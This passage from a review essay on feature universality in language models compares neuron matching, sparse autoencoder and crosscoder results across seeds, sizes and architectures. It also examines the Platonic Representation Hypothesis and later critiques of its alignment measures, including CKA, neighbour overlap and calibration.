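Each point on the curves compares models of similar size, so the curves do not show whether a large model keeps what a small one learned. Pythia-12B could share many neurons with OPT-13B even if it had lost half of those that Pythia-160M shares with OPT-125M. The shift towards code and mathematics does not show this either, because the number of neurons for general prose can grow even as their share of the total falls. Rising totals from other methods have the same limitation. For example, *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 433 interpretable dictionary entries for a model of 0.5 billion parameters and 14,022 for a model of 8 billion from another family.

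The procedure would also work on models of different sizes. For example, someone could run the same text through Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B and look for the small model's neurons in the large one. Gurnee and colleagues say they did not study larger models because calculating all the pairwise correlations takes a lot of compute. But a small model paired with a large one requires fewer correlations than the pairs of large models that Dravid and colleagues have since matched.

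*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) used the same analysis to test whether five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, represent several time-related variables in separate parts of the activation space. A measure of how much the variables interact stayed between 12.1% and 15.9% in all five models and showed no steady trend with size. It was about 50% when the researchers shuffled the data. The same kind of structure therefore appears in small and large models of one family. But the researchers analysed each model separately, so the result does not match particular neurons or features in a small model to those in a large one.

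*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how models arrange emotions relative to one another and found a correlation of 0.919 between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the highest in its data for any pair from different model releases. This is weaker evidence for universality than a similar match between independently trained models would be, because Meta made the 3B model by pruning the 8B model and then training it partly on the outputs of larger Llama models.

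Experiments suggest that small and large models are most likely to differ on rare tasks. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), small models briefly encoded a rare task after seeing an example of it, but updates from common tasks overwrote it before the next example arrived. Wider models retained more between examples and built on it, while width made little difference to the common tasks. This suggests that a large model would keep the common features of a small one and add rarer ones, which would also fit the drift of shared neurons towards code and mathematics. No one has yet tested this prediction by matching the neurons of a small model with those of a large one.

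## Features found by sparse dictionaries across seeds, sizes and architectures

Matching neurons only makes sense if both networks have neurons of the same kind. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which was trained on the same text but has no real counterpart to a transformer's layers of neurons. They found almost no correlation between Pythia's neurons and their nearest equivalent in Mamba. The two models might have had different features, or the same features spread differently over their parts. Sparse autoencoders help distinguish these possibilities because a dictionary entry can point in any direction in activation space, regardless of which neurons it combines.

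Some researchers train one dictionary per model and look for entries that match across the dictionaries. Others train a single dictionary for several models at once and check which models use each entry.

### Matching entries by their activations

To match entries, researchers run the same text through both models and look for entries that fire together. The score for entry i of the first dictionary is its highest correlation with any entry j of the second:

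ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the strengths of the two entries on each token, and corr is the same Pearson correlation as for neurons. The match does not have to be mutual, as it does for a Rosetta pair.

Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24, then compared the two models' dictionaries on a million tokens. The average match score was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's entries had a match in Mamba that scored above 0.95.

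To judge whether 0.74 is high, the team ran two further comparisons with the architecture unchanged. A second Pythia, trained from another random seed, gave an average of 0.76, and a second set of dictionaries for the same Pythia gave 0.81. So even with the same model, the average falls 0.19 short of a perfect match. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba by a further 0.02, so architecture seems to make little difference to the features at this size. The true gap may be a bit larger than 0.02, because Mamba has twice as many layers. This gives twice as many candidates for each match, and the best of more candidates tends to score higher.

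The average also depends on how simple the features are. When Wang and colleagues inspected the matched pairs, those with correlations close to 1 mostly fired on a single token, such as a digit, a word ending or a punctuation mark. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different passages. Features below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Complexity ratings by GPT-4o showed the same pattern. This weakens the headline figure somewhat, because the identity of a token is already in the input, so any two language models would be expected to represent it. To allow for complexity, the team subtracted each feature's score against the second Pythia from its score against Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features.

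### One circuit in two architectures

Two models can share features and still compute with them differently, so Wang and colleagues also studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If a model with this ability has read A B and A appears again later, it predicts B.

When token A is followed by token B in a text and A later appears again, transformers predict B mainly through two attention heads (components that move information between tokens). At the position of B, one head copies in information about the previous token, A. At the second A, the other head uses that information to attend to B and raises the model's score for B as the next token.

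Mamba has no attention heads. It has a running state and a small convolution that mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. To find Mamba's circuit, the team ran the model on a text in which another token replaced B, then inserted activations from that run into a normal run, one path at a time. If the score for B fell, that path carried information about B. Replacing the running state at layer 17 had by far the largest effect. The information entered that state at the token after B, where the convolution combines the vectors for A and B.

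Both models therefore store the pair and look it up when A appears again, which the team considers the same algorithm. Mamba stores the pair one token later than it needs to, and the team could not explain why. They chose this one circuit because it was simple and already well understood in transformers, and they did not measure the similarity numerically. The result shows that different models can agree in how they use features as well as in which features they learn, but it does not show how often this happens.

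### The geometry of matched features

Another test is whether matched features are related to one another in the same way in both models, for instance whether two features that are close together in one model are also close in the other. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. The pairs they compared included Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, and two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

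They first matched entries by activation correlation, then compared the directions of the matched entries using two scores that ignore rotation. SVCCA measures how well linear transformations can line up the two sets of directions. RSA measures whether the distances between features in one model rank in the same order as the distances in the other. For a baseline, they shuffled the pairs and scored them again.

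Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but the RSA score means that the detailed pattern of distances agrees only weakly. Groups of related features often scored well on SVCCA. In one pair of layers from the two Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Country features scored 0.72 in the same layers, but 0.39 in the layers compared between the two generations of Gemma, which was not significantly better than shuffling.

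These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their top five tokens, and dropped cases where several features had the same partner. That usually left about 20% of pairs, and only 7% for the Llama models. The filter discards some genuine matches, such as two comma features, and favours pairs that already look alike, so these percentages don't measure how many features the models share. The correlations also come from samples of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, in which a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens will probably not appear.

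### How far two dictionaries of one model agree

Anyone who matches dictionaries across models assumes that a dictionary depends mainly on the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 entries, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

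Each entry has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activation. Paulo and Belrose matched the entries of the first dictionary one-to-one with entries of the second, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time choosing the pairs with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

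Only 42% of dictionary entries were shared. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the entries in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unmatched entries had clear meanings, so they were not all noise. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, 30% were shared.

Even if two models had exactly the same features, dictionaries like these would leave more than half of their entries without a counterpart. An unmatched entry is therefore very weak evidence that the models differ.

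The 42% overlap depends partly on how the dictionaries were trained. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries get larger and rises with longer training. It is also lower for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input, than for autoencoders that penalise the entries' total strength, such as those of Wang and colleagues. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries trained with this penalty, reported an overlap above 90%. Because the Llama dictionaries also had four times as many entries, the drop from 42% to 30% does not show that features are less reproducible in larger models.

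In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to study which dictionary entries fail to recur. For each entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an entry had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but few entries were close to that figure. Many recurred in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

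Removing the stable entries damaged the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions and in 11% of those for stable entries.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable entries often span largely the same subspace from seed to seed, even though their individual directions change. Suppose one dictionary describes a four-dimensional subspace with four perpendicular directions, and another uses four equal mixtures of them. Every direction in one dictionary then has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the other. No pair reaches 0.7, so the matching procedure finds no matches, even though both dictionaries span the same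 subspace.

This explanation is plausible, but some of the overlap between seeds would occur by chance because the subspace is large. By the team's measure, the unstable entries span about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length.

The amount of training data also affects which features a dictionary finds. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million, using the criterion of Paulo and Belrose. For one TopK variant, the share of entries that matched the reference was 2.2% at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. Yet the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions, the usual test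 of quality, almost as well as the reference did.

The study varied the amount of data rather than the seed, and its dictionaries may have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the entry has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if thousands of entries had independent random starts. If the starting weights were the same, dictionaries trained from independent starts on so little data could agree even less.

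Unstable dictionary entries tend to be rare ones, which complicates the question of scaling more than any other finding here. The evidence from neurons suggested that larger models add features for rare and specialised inputs, and a missing match is hardest to interpret for those features.

### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder avoids matching by training one dictionary on two models together. For each piece of text, it computes one strength fᵢ per entry from both models' activations, then rebuilds each model's activations using separate decoder directions:

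x̂ᴬ = Σᵢ fᵢ·dᵢᴬ and x̂ᴮ = Σᵢ fᵢ·dᵢᴮ

To see which model an entry belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value of 0.5 means the entry contributes equally to both models, and a value of 1 means it contributes only to model A.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. Crosscoders had previously been useful mainly for comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. The main comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, used a dictionary of 131,072 entries and 100 million aligned pairs of activations.

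Standard crosscoders are biased towards shared entries. Only a limited number of entries can be active at once, so training favours entries that reduce the error in both models over those that reduce it in only one. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, the 500 entries that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen averaged 0.17, so even the extreme cases contributed something to both models. The bias also appeared in a simulation with known concepts, where crosscoders learned shared concepts before those unique to one model.

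To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some entries for each model by fixing the other model's decoder direction at zero. In the simulation, this recovered more of the unique concepts but also produced more false ones. In the main experiments, they set the exclusive share at 5% in advance, so that figure does not measure how much the two models differ.

Some of the entries reserved for one model corresponded to real differences between the two. One in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama controlled assertions of American superiority. Adding either entry's direction to its own model's activations changed the answers a lot, while the equivalent intervention in the other model did almost nothing. But most of the reserved entries did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and results varied between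 runs. Across three random seeds, the broad Communist Party feature appeared all three times and the American one twice.

"Exclusive" also has a narrow meaning here. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no single direction corresponding to Qwen's for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. They stress that Llama may well have the concept. This still counts as a difference in features for the universality hypothesis, but the models need not differ in what they know.

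They also tested whether the shared entries mean the same thing in both models. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found without the crosscoder, and approximated it with shared entries. They then built the corresponding direction for Qwen from the same entries, and Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way. This result is better evidence that the models share features than a value of R near 0.5, because it tests how the features affect behaviour.

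### What a cosine near zero shows

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific text and stories. One was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. A standard crosscoder classified many entries as shared, but the decoder directions for these entries in the two models had cosines close to zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the crosscoder overestimates what the models have in common.

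The cosines do not support this conclusion, though it may still be right. A cosine compares two lists of numbers position by position, and position 5 in one model has no particular connection with position 5 in a model trained from different random weights. If we copied a network, rotated its activation space at random, and adjusted the surrounding weights to keep its outputs the same, the copy would have exactly the same features as the original. But in a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine between a feature's old and new directions would typically be about 1/√768, or 0.04, in magnitude. We should therefore expect cosines near zero between independently trained models even if they share every feature.

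In their simulation, Jiralerspong and Bricken apply a random transformation to one model's concepts because real models have no common coordinates. Cosine similarity is informative for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, since fine-tuning starts from the same coordinates. It is also informative for comparing two dictionaries trained on the same model, which is why Paulo and Belrose could use it.

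A better test would compare how directions relate to each other within each model. Researchers could fit one rotation or linear map between the two models' directions using half of the supposedly shared entries, then check whether it also matches the other half. If it did, the near-zero cosines would not be evidence against shared features. If it didn't, many of the supposedly shared entries might pair unrelated features that happen to occur in the same texts.

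Chaudhari and colleagues instead designated some entries as shared and forced each to use the same decoder direction in both models. The revised crosscoder gave 18,940 shared entries, 3,226 for the dense model only and 910 for the mixture-of-experts model only. The designated entries had cosines near 1 only because the method ties their directions together. Other entries classified as shared had low cosines, some near −1. By these counts, 82% of entries are shared, but this figure depends on how many entries were designated and on the penalties applied to them, so it is weak evidence of how much the models have in common.

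### Having each model choose its own entries

A crosscoder uses both models' activations to determine which entries are active, so some of the apparent agreement between the models comes from the method. A useful check is whether the same entries would be active if the crosscoder used each model's activations alone.

Universal SAEs, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced for vision models in 2025, make such a check possible. For each batch of inputs during training, one randomly chosen model's activations determine the strengths of the dictionary entries, and those strengths must reconstruct the activations of all the models. Each model's activations must therefore be enough on their own to select the entries.

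Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, developed a related method for language models. They used four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. The models split text into tokens differently, so the team aligned stretches of text that ended at the same place in all four. Each model m has its own encoder, which gives a list of strengths aₘ over the common dictionary. In half of the training steps, the active entries are the k largest in the sum

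Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖

where the division stops the model with the largest activations from dominating. In the other half, one random model chooses alone. The training objective also asks each model's strengths to rebuild the activations of the other three.

When entries were selected independently for each model after training, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries and 76.0% for a universal SAE trained on the same four models. For a typical token, 59 of the 128 entries selected for each model were shared by all four. The strengths of an entry in different models had a median correlation of 0.785, 1.8 times the value for separate dictionaries matched after training.

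Ognev and colleagues concede that training directly encourages models to choose the same entries and give them similar strengths, which are two of their three measures of sharing. It does not encourage the third, that an entry's description carries over to other models. Descriptions that were clear for at least one model transferred well to the others, but only 17% of the shared descriptions met that standard. The models also seem to use the shared entries somewhat differently, since scores for an entry's effect on a model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

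The result shows that simple encoders can translate four quite different models into one list of entries with little loss of accuracy, but not that the models would have produced the same list independently. Variance explained is also an average over tokens, and rare tokens affect it little, so the dictionary could lack a feature that only one model has, for an unusual subject, and still score almost as well.

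### Models of different sizes

Comparisons of Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, and of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, provide some of the evidence on size that neuron matching lacks. In each pair, the larger model has counterparts for some of the smaller model's features, in a broadly similar arrangement. But Lan and colleagues used dictionaries of the same size for both models in a pair, with 32,768 entries for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma. Even if the larger model had ten times as many features, its dictionary would have the same number of entries, so these comparisons cannot test whether the larger model has more features, which the argument for a ceiling depends on.

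*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) compared a larger and a smaller model by how often the same features fire on both a passage and its translation. The larger model shared more of its features between languages.

A larger model may replace some of a smaller model's features as well as add new ones. Suppose a small model has one feature for "large" in English and another for "grand" in French, while a larger model has a single feature for the idea of size. The larger model has fewer features for this concept, and its feature is not one of the small model's. A model could therefore improve while its list of features became shorter.

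This comparison is also uncertain because a dictionary can split one feature into separate entries for each language, so the measured overlap depends on how well each dictionary suits its model. The result also concerns features shared between languages within each model, and does not match the larger model's features with the smaller model's.

### Where agreement is strongest

Features of different models tend to agree most at similar relative depths, especially in the middle of the network. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia, which has 12 layers, with Mamba, which has 24, and found that a feature in Pythia's layer l usually has its best match around Mamba's layer 2l. Lan and colleagues found that similarity was highest between middle layers, lower in early and late layers, and not significant for the first layer. Some of this pattern may come from the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found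 that two dictionaries trained on the same model also agree less in the earlier layers and the last layer, so the middle layers would look more universal even if the models agreed equally at every depth.

Differences in architecture seem to matter little. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with RWKV, another alternative to the transformer, and reached the same conclusion. Ognev and colleagues attached further models to their finished dictionary, training only a new encoder and decoder for each. One was Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different form of attention from a standard transformer's. The dictionary explained 97% as much of that model's variance as a dictionary made for it alone. For Hunyuan-1.8B, a transformer from a laboratory that had supplied none of the original models, the figure was 101%.

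Differences in training may matter more than differences in architecture, although no study here isolates them. Pythia and Mamba learned from the same text, and their separately trained dictionaries had an average best correlation of 0.74. The four models of Ognev and colleagues came from different developers, and the 1.8-fold improvement implies a value of only about 0.44 for their separate dictionaries. Part of that gap must come from the type of dictionary and the way the team aligned the text. But the clearest features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in only one of the models they compared concern politics and refusing requests for copyrighted text. These probably reflect developers' choices more than network design.

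The measured percentage of shared features depends heavily on the dictionary, the threshold and the filter, so no single figure is reliable. The best-supported claim is that language models of similar size share most of the common features that account for most of the variance in their activations, particularly if they were trained on similar text. This is close to what the strong form of universality predicts for common features. For rare features, researchers cannot yet tell with the available dictionaries whether a difference comes from the models or from separate runs of the autoencoder.

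## Whether whole representations converge as models grow

Researchers can compare whole representations without deciding what counts as one feature. They run the same inputs through two networks and measure how closely the networks match in which inputs they represent as similar. This measure, called representational alignment, is coarser than feature matching, because two networks can both place dogs near wolves while relying on different properties of the animals. But it works for any pair of networks, even if one was trained only on images and the other only on text, and the boldest claim that larger models are converging is based on it.

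### Two measures of alignment

Both main measures start from tables of similarities. For n inputs, the entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the first network's activation vectors for inputs i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the same quantity for the second network. Both tables are n × n, even if the networks have different widths. Rotating a network's activation space leaves its table unchanged, so the tables can be compared even though the two networks have no common coordinates.

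Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole tables. Researchers first subtract each network's average activation vector, which gives the centred tables K̄ and L̄, and then compute

CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the k inputs closest to each input. If A(i) is the set of neighbours of input i in the first network and B(i) is the set in the second, then

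overlap = (1/nk) × Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)|

which is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common.

Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA can differ a lot. Suppose network A places six inputs along a line, with cat at 0, dog at 1, car at 10, lorry at 11, apple at 20 and pear at 21. Network B swaps the positions of the animals and the vehicles and leaves the fruit in place. Every input keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. CKA is only about 0.25, because the vehicles lie in the middle in A and the animals do in B.

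Unrelated networks score above zero on both measures by chance. With 1,000 inputs and 10 neighbours, each of an input's neighbours in network A has a 10 in 999 chance of also being its neighbour in network B, so the expected overlap is about 0.01. The chance level of CKA depends on the networks' width, and this dependence has become a central issue in the debate about convergence.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

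Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks with different designs, objectives and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and a sufficiently good model recovers the world behind them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the work began in early 2023, when it was becoming clear that scaling improved models at many tasks, but not why.

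In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. They grouped the models by how many of 19 image classification tasks each could solve, then measured the neighbour overlap within each group. The overlap was higher among the models that solved more tasks.

This experiment is better evidence that competent models resemble one another than that large ones do. Much of the difference in competence among its 78 models probably comes from their training data, since 49 of them were ResNet-18 networks trained on different real and synthetic image collections, and another 12 were ResNet-50s.

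The second experiment compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The vision model processed the images, the language model processed the captions, and the team computed the neighbour overlap between their representations. The language models came in several sizes from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). For each pair of models, the team compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the best score. Language models that predicted text better were also more closely aligned with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

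The scores were low, however. The highest was about 0.16, so the two models shared, on average, between one and two of each input's ten neighbours. This is well above the chance level of about 0.01 for a single pair of layers, but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

Part of the gap must come from the captions, which leave out most of what an image contains. When the team used longer captions, alignment rose. They suggest that the information the two inputs share limits how high alignment can go. For example, a caption cannot fully convey what a solar eclipse looks like, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to express in a picture.

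They also cite experiments on model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use what the early ones represent. Lenc and Vedaldi did this in 2015 with vision networks trained on different collections of photographs, and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Merullo and colleagues later connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear map, and the combination could describe images. Unlike similarity scores, these experiments test whether one network can use another's representation. But a combined network can succeed by using only the features that the task needs, so stitching does not show that two networks share all their features.

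### Why representations might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- **More tasks.** A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness. If it also has to count people and read road signs, far fewer representations will do. Larger and more varied training data therefore leave networks with fewer possible solutions.
- **More capacity.** If there is one best representation, two small networks may be unable to express it and may settle on different approximations. Two large networks can both get close to it.
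- **A bias towards simplicity.** A large network could fit the same data in a huge number of ways, but training tends to favour simple solutions. The team suggests that this bias grows stronger with size, which would stop large networks from drifting apart.

The argument from capacity assumes that one representation is best. If several are equally good, there is no reason to expect extra capacity to make two networks learn the same one.

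The team also proves that convergence would happen in an idealised world made of separate events, where every event has exactly one image and one sentence. The proof concerns contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the best solution satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where f(a) is the network's vector for observation a. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If each has a probability of 5% and they occur together 1% of the time, they do so four times as often as chance predicts, and the value is log 4. Because images and sentences correspond one-to-one to events, an image model and a text model end up with the same table of similarities.

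The team tested this idea with real data on colour. They built one map of colours from how often pixel colours appear near each other in photographs, and others from language models' representations of sentences about 20 colour words. The maps resembled one another and a standard map of how people perceive colour.

In the idealised world, a network that matches the whole table of pointwise mutual information has nothing more to learn from the contrastive task. This is close to the ceiling argument, but it puts no practical limit on size, because matching the table exactly for N events can require up to N dimensions. With many events, that could be far more than any real network has.

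The natural abstraction hypothesis attributes convergence to the structure of the physical world. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposes that for most systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system. For example, someone across the street from a tree needs to know its position, height and species, but not the angle of every leaf. If high-level concepts are summaries of this kind, many different learners should arrive at roughly the same ones. In a set of slides, Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

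A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that different languages, cultures and academic fields produce different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly identical. This counts against a strict version of the hypothesis, although a language can lack a word for a concept that its speakers could easily learn.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, would give some support to the idea that features are limited in number, because a model would need only a short summary of each system. But the hypothesis does not limit the number of systems, and a model that predicts text can also benefit from details that a summary leaves out.

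Alignment is also weak evidence about what models represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A mental state that responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in poor light, and these responses alone do not determine whether it represents dogs or a wider category that includes badly lit horses. Finding the same state in a second network does not determine this either. They conclude that the evidence for convergence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. The universality hypothesis needs only this weaker claim.

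### How chance and size inflate the scores

Networks can have high alignment scores without having learned anything in common. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, reports a CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for untrained models with random weights. The researchers attribute much of the similarity to shared architecture and conclude that training makes representations more different. At the least, a CKA of 0.6 between two language models is not evidence that training made their representations more similar.

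Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two further problems, both of which get worse as models grow.

First, CKA can rise with width even when two networks' representations are unrelated. CKA compares tables of dot products between each network's activations on the same inputs. In a very wide space, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, which makes them look alike. For random activations with equal variance in every direction, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs and d is the width of both networks. With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.2 at a width of 256 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is usually lower. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is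 the number of neighbours compared, so it does not depend on width.

The second problem is that deeper models have more chances to score well if researchers report the best score among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image has the wrong caption, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Repeating this many times shows what scores chance produces. They then take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and convert the real score s into

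calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the procedure of Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations seem to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours are. They found the same contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap when they compared language models with video models.

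They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which limits the claimed convergence to local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic version, because two models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours, but the reverse need not hold.

Shuffling does not correct for the similarity that *Convergence Without Understanding* found in untrained models. Two untrained language models can be similar simply because they are given the same text. Shuffling destroys that similarity too, so the models would still score above the threshold. The comparison between images and captions is much less affected by this problem because the two models share no raw input. Despite its low scores, it is therefore some of the best evidence that models learn similar structure.

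### The dispute over global structure

CKA uses all pairs of inputs and compares the sizes of their similarities, whereas neighbour overlap uses only close pairs and ignores the sizes. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that either of these differences could explain the contrast that Gröger and colleagues had found.

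To separate them, the team needed a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs with the smallest total length of links. They built it by starting with the closest pair and repeatedly adding the shortest link that joins two separate groups, until everything was connected. A tree on n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of those links that appear in both models' trees. In the example with six inputs, three of the five links in each tree appear in both (cat to dog, car to lorry and apple to pear), so the score is 0.6.

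They also made versions of both measures that take distances into account. A shared link or neighbour counts fully only if the two models give it the same distance, after a rescaling that puts the models' distances on a common footing. Otherwise its weight is

exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)|/t)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two distances and a smaller t is stricter. With t = 1, a link that is twice as long in one model as in the other has half its full weight. With t = 0.01, a difference of only 1% reduces the weight to about 0.37.

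After calibration, neighbour overlap and spanning-tree overlap both generally rose with model capability. As You et al. made the distance requirement stricter, the scores fell and the trend flattened at both scales. They conclude that relations between inputs converge globally as well as locally, and that distances converge much less. But the strictest settings are weak evidence for the claim about distances. At t = 0.0001, a difference of 0.1% removes nearly all of a link's weight, and probably few independently trained networks could agree that closely.

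In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues challenged both earlier interpretations in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They arrange tests of alignment by strength, where one test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. When agreement must be exact, matching all distances is stronger than matching the order of distances, which is stronger than matching each input's nearest neighbours. Matching spanning trees is also weaker than matching the order of distances, but in general it neither implies matching neighbours nor follows from it. The tests form a mathematical structure called a lattice, so the team calls its proposal the Lattice Representation Hypothesis. On this view, studies disagree because they apply tests at different points of the lattice. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about the strongest test, but its main evidence comes from a weaker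 one.

Shi and colleagues question how much spanning trees add. Every spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and in the vision and language models they studied, these links make up about 88% of the links that both trees share. In the six-input example, all the shared links are of this kind. The remaining shared links are more common than chance would predict, but the team did not establish a trend with model size. This leaves little support for the claim that relations converge globally.

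They also show that calibration can remove a trend or even reverse it. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a chance threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.32. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.19, so the large model now scores lower. When the score is the best one over all layers, its threshold grows with the number of dimensions that the activations effectively use, and can therefore rise faster than the measured score. For the first LLaMA models, calibration changed the trend of CKA with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they calibrated scores for a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its sign. The LLaMA example involves only one model family, but it is enough to leave the question of global convergence open.

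In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger test sets unless the number of neighbours grows too. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to a change in what the test measures. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so models must agree on much finer distinctions in the larger set. When Shi and colleagues kept the percentage fixed, overlap was close to stable in most of the settings they tried. Models therefore seem to agree on broad neighbourhoods much more than on the closest matches.

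### An explanation in terms of features

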